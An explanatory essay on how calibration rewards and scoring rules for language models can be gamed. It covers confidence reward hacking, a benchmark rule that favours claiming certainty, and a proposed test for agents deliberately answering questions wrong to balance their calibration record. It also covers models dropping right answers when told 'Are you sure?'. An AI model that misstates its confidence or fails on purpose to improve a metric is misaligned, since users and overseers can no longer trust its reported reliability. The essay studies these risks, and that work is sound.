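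A model can also end up overconfident because the optimizer distorts a sound reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward for a group of responses to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Tan and colleagues left out the division because of a calibration bias that Bereket and Leskovec had reported in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a paper on overconfidence in forecasts of uncertain events.

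A simple case shows how the division can cause overconfidence. Suppose a model is learning to forecast an event with a 70% chance, and its forecasts are all close to 80%. Under the Brier score, the slope of the penalty is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 if the event happens, which pushes the forecast up, and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 if it doesn't, which pushes it down. The average push is

0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.6 = −0.2,

so the forecasts move down towards 70%, as they should. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes equally strong, because the rewards in the group are spread out more when the slope is steeper. The average push is then proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the forecasts climb towards 100%.

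In effect, the division turns the Brier score into the linear score, which is maximized by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%. But overconfidence doesn't increase the model's reward, which is still highest at 70%. This bias therefore differs from gaming, where the unwanted behaviour earns more. A developer can remove the bias by changing the algorithm, but fixing confidence reward hacking requires changing the reward.

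The shape of a non-hackable reward also matters when training is imperfect. Under RLCR, a model with a 70% chance of success loses 0.04 in expected reward whether it says 50% or 90%. Under the hybrid of Brier and log scores, it loses 0.05 for saying 50% and 0.13 for saying 90%, so overconfidence is penalised more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards from most lenient on overconfidence to most lenient on underconfidence. On BigMath, the model they rewarded only for right answers stated a confidence 32 percentage points above its accuracy on average. Among the rewards that depend on confidence, the one most lenient on overconfidence reduced this gap to 18 points, RLCR reduced it to 2, and the hybrid reduced it to less than 1.

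Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that RLCR itself can reduce accuracy. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% when they rewarded only right answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. RLCR does not reward failing on purpose, so the more likely cause seems to be the difficulty of learning two things at once.

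Their own method asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. It adds a penalty when this differs from the confidence in a right answer, and another when it is high for a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 56.5%, and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.18. However, the reward is no longer exactly proper. If both penalties have weight λ, the best confidence to state for an answer with a chance *c* of being right is

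*c*/(1 + λ*c*(1 − *c*)).

A model with a 70% chance of being right does best to state 68.6% when λ is 0.1 and 58% when λ is 1. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from the reward favouring understated confidence, which offsets the usual overconfidence.

### A benchmark that rewards certainty

Scores used only for evaluation can be faulty too. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 questions on mathematics and reasoning, and then asked how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 100. A model that stated a confidence of *x* gained *x* points if its answer was right and lost *x* if it was wrong.

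If the chance of being right is *c*, the expected number of points is

*cx* − (1 − *c*)*x* = (2*c* − 1)*x*.

As with the linear score, the best report is therefore an extreme, either 100 if the answer is more likely right than wrong or 1 if it is more likely wrong. A calibrated model that is right 70% of the time and always says 70 averages 28 points per question. If it always said 100, it would average 40.

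Saadat and Nemzer interpret a positive score as a sign of good calibration. The accuracy figures that they report make it possible to calculate what each model would have scored by always saying 100:

| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Actual score | Score for always saying 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 13,795 | 13,800 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 8,543 | 6,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7,876 | 6,200 |
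| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | −1,785 | −5,400 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score, but it would have scored five points more by always claiming certainty. That strategy would have given it an ECE of 0.155, since it was wrong on 15.5% of the questions. Its lead therefore comes from its accuracy and isn't evidence of good calibration. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than they would have by always claiming certainty, so their stated confidence must have been lower on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Llama-4-Scout would have lost only 54 points by always claiming certainty.

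There is no sign that the models exploited the rule, since the question about confidence didn't mention it. A model would have an incentive to exploit the rule if a developer trained it on this score or explained the rule in the prompt.

The rule at least gives no reason to fail on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer loses at least one point, while an honest attempt with a confidence of 1 loses less on average. The Brier-based reward with *k* = 2, unlike this rule, makes truthful confidence best for any given answer, but it can also make a wrong answer better than a right one. A developer has to check whether a reward encourages either misstated confidence or deliberate errors.

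### Showing a model its own record

An agent that gets a grade after each answer has the running record it needs to balance past errors. A language model can also deliberately fail at any time, whereas the forecasters in the earlier examples had to wait for events that were sure to happen or sure not to.

Suppose an agent has stated 70% on 20 questions and got 17 right. At 70%, 14 right answers would be expected, so the bin's gap is +3 and the ECE is 0.15. If the agent now deliberately gets four more questions wrong, stating 70% on each, the bin holds 17 right answers out of 24, close to the expected 16.8. The ECE falls to 0.008, but accuracy drops from 85% to 71% and the Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.21. A negative gap, where too few answers were right, is harder to close because the agent has to wait for questions it is nearly sure to get right and understate its confidence on them.

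None of the training experiments above tests this, because the models never saw their grades. Tan and colleagues came closest in their prompts for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. They told the models to expect points for right answers and calibration, and to maximize the total over all questions. But they didn't provide a scoring formula or a running score, and they asked each question in a separate prompt. In Damani and colleagues' prediction task, the model saw earlier outcomes but not its own earlier forecasts.

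A direct test would give an agent a long series of questions in one session and grade each answer before asking the next question. In one group of runs, the agent would aim for a low ECE, and in another, for a low Brier score, which gives no reason to balance. If the agent's errors tended to cancel existing gaps only in the first group, that would be evidence of balancing. The experimenter would also have to look for sudden failures on questions the model normally gets right, since these can close a gap even when the stated confidence is not unusual.

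The test would need another control, because feedback can change a model's answers even when it contains no information. In a separate run, Saadat and Nemzer replied "Are you sure?" to all 200 answers, right or wrong. GPT-5.2's right answers fell from 133 to 67, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 169 to 174. When they replied "You are wrong!" instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's right answers fell from 131 to 49. A model that abandons right answers when criticized could produce a run of failures after a bad grade without pursuing any score. Giving random grades in some runs would show how much of the change comes from criticism alone.
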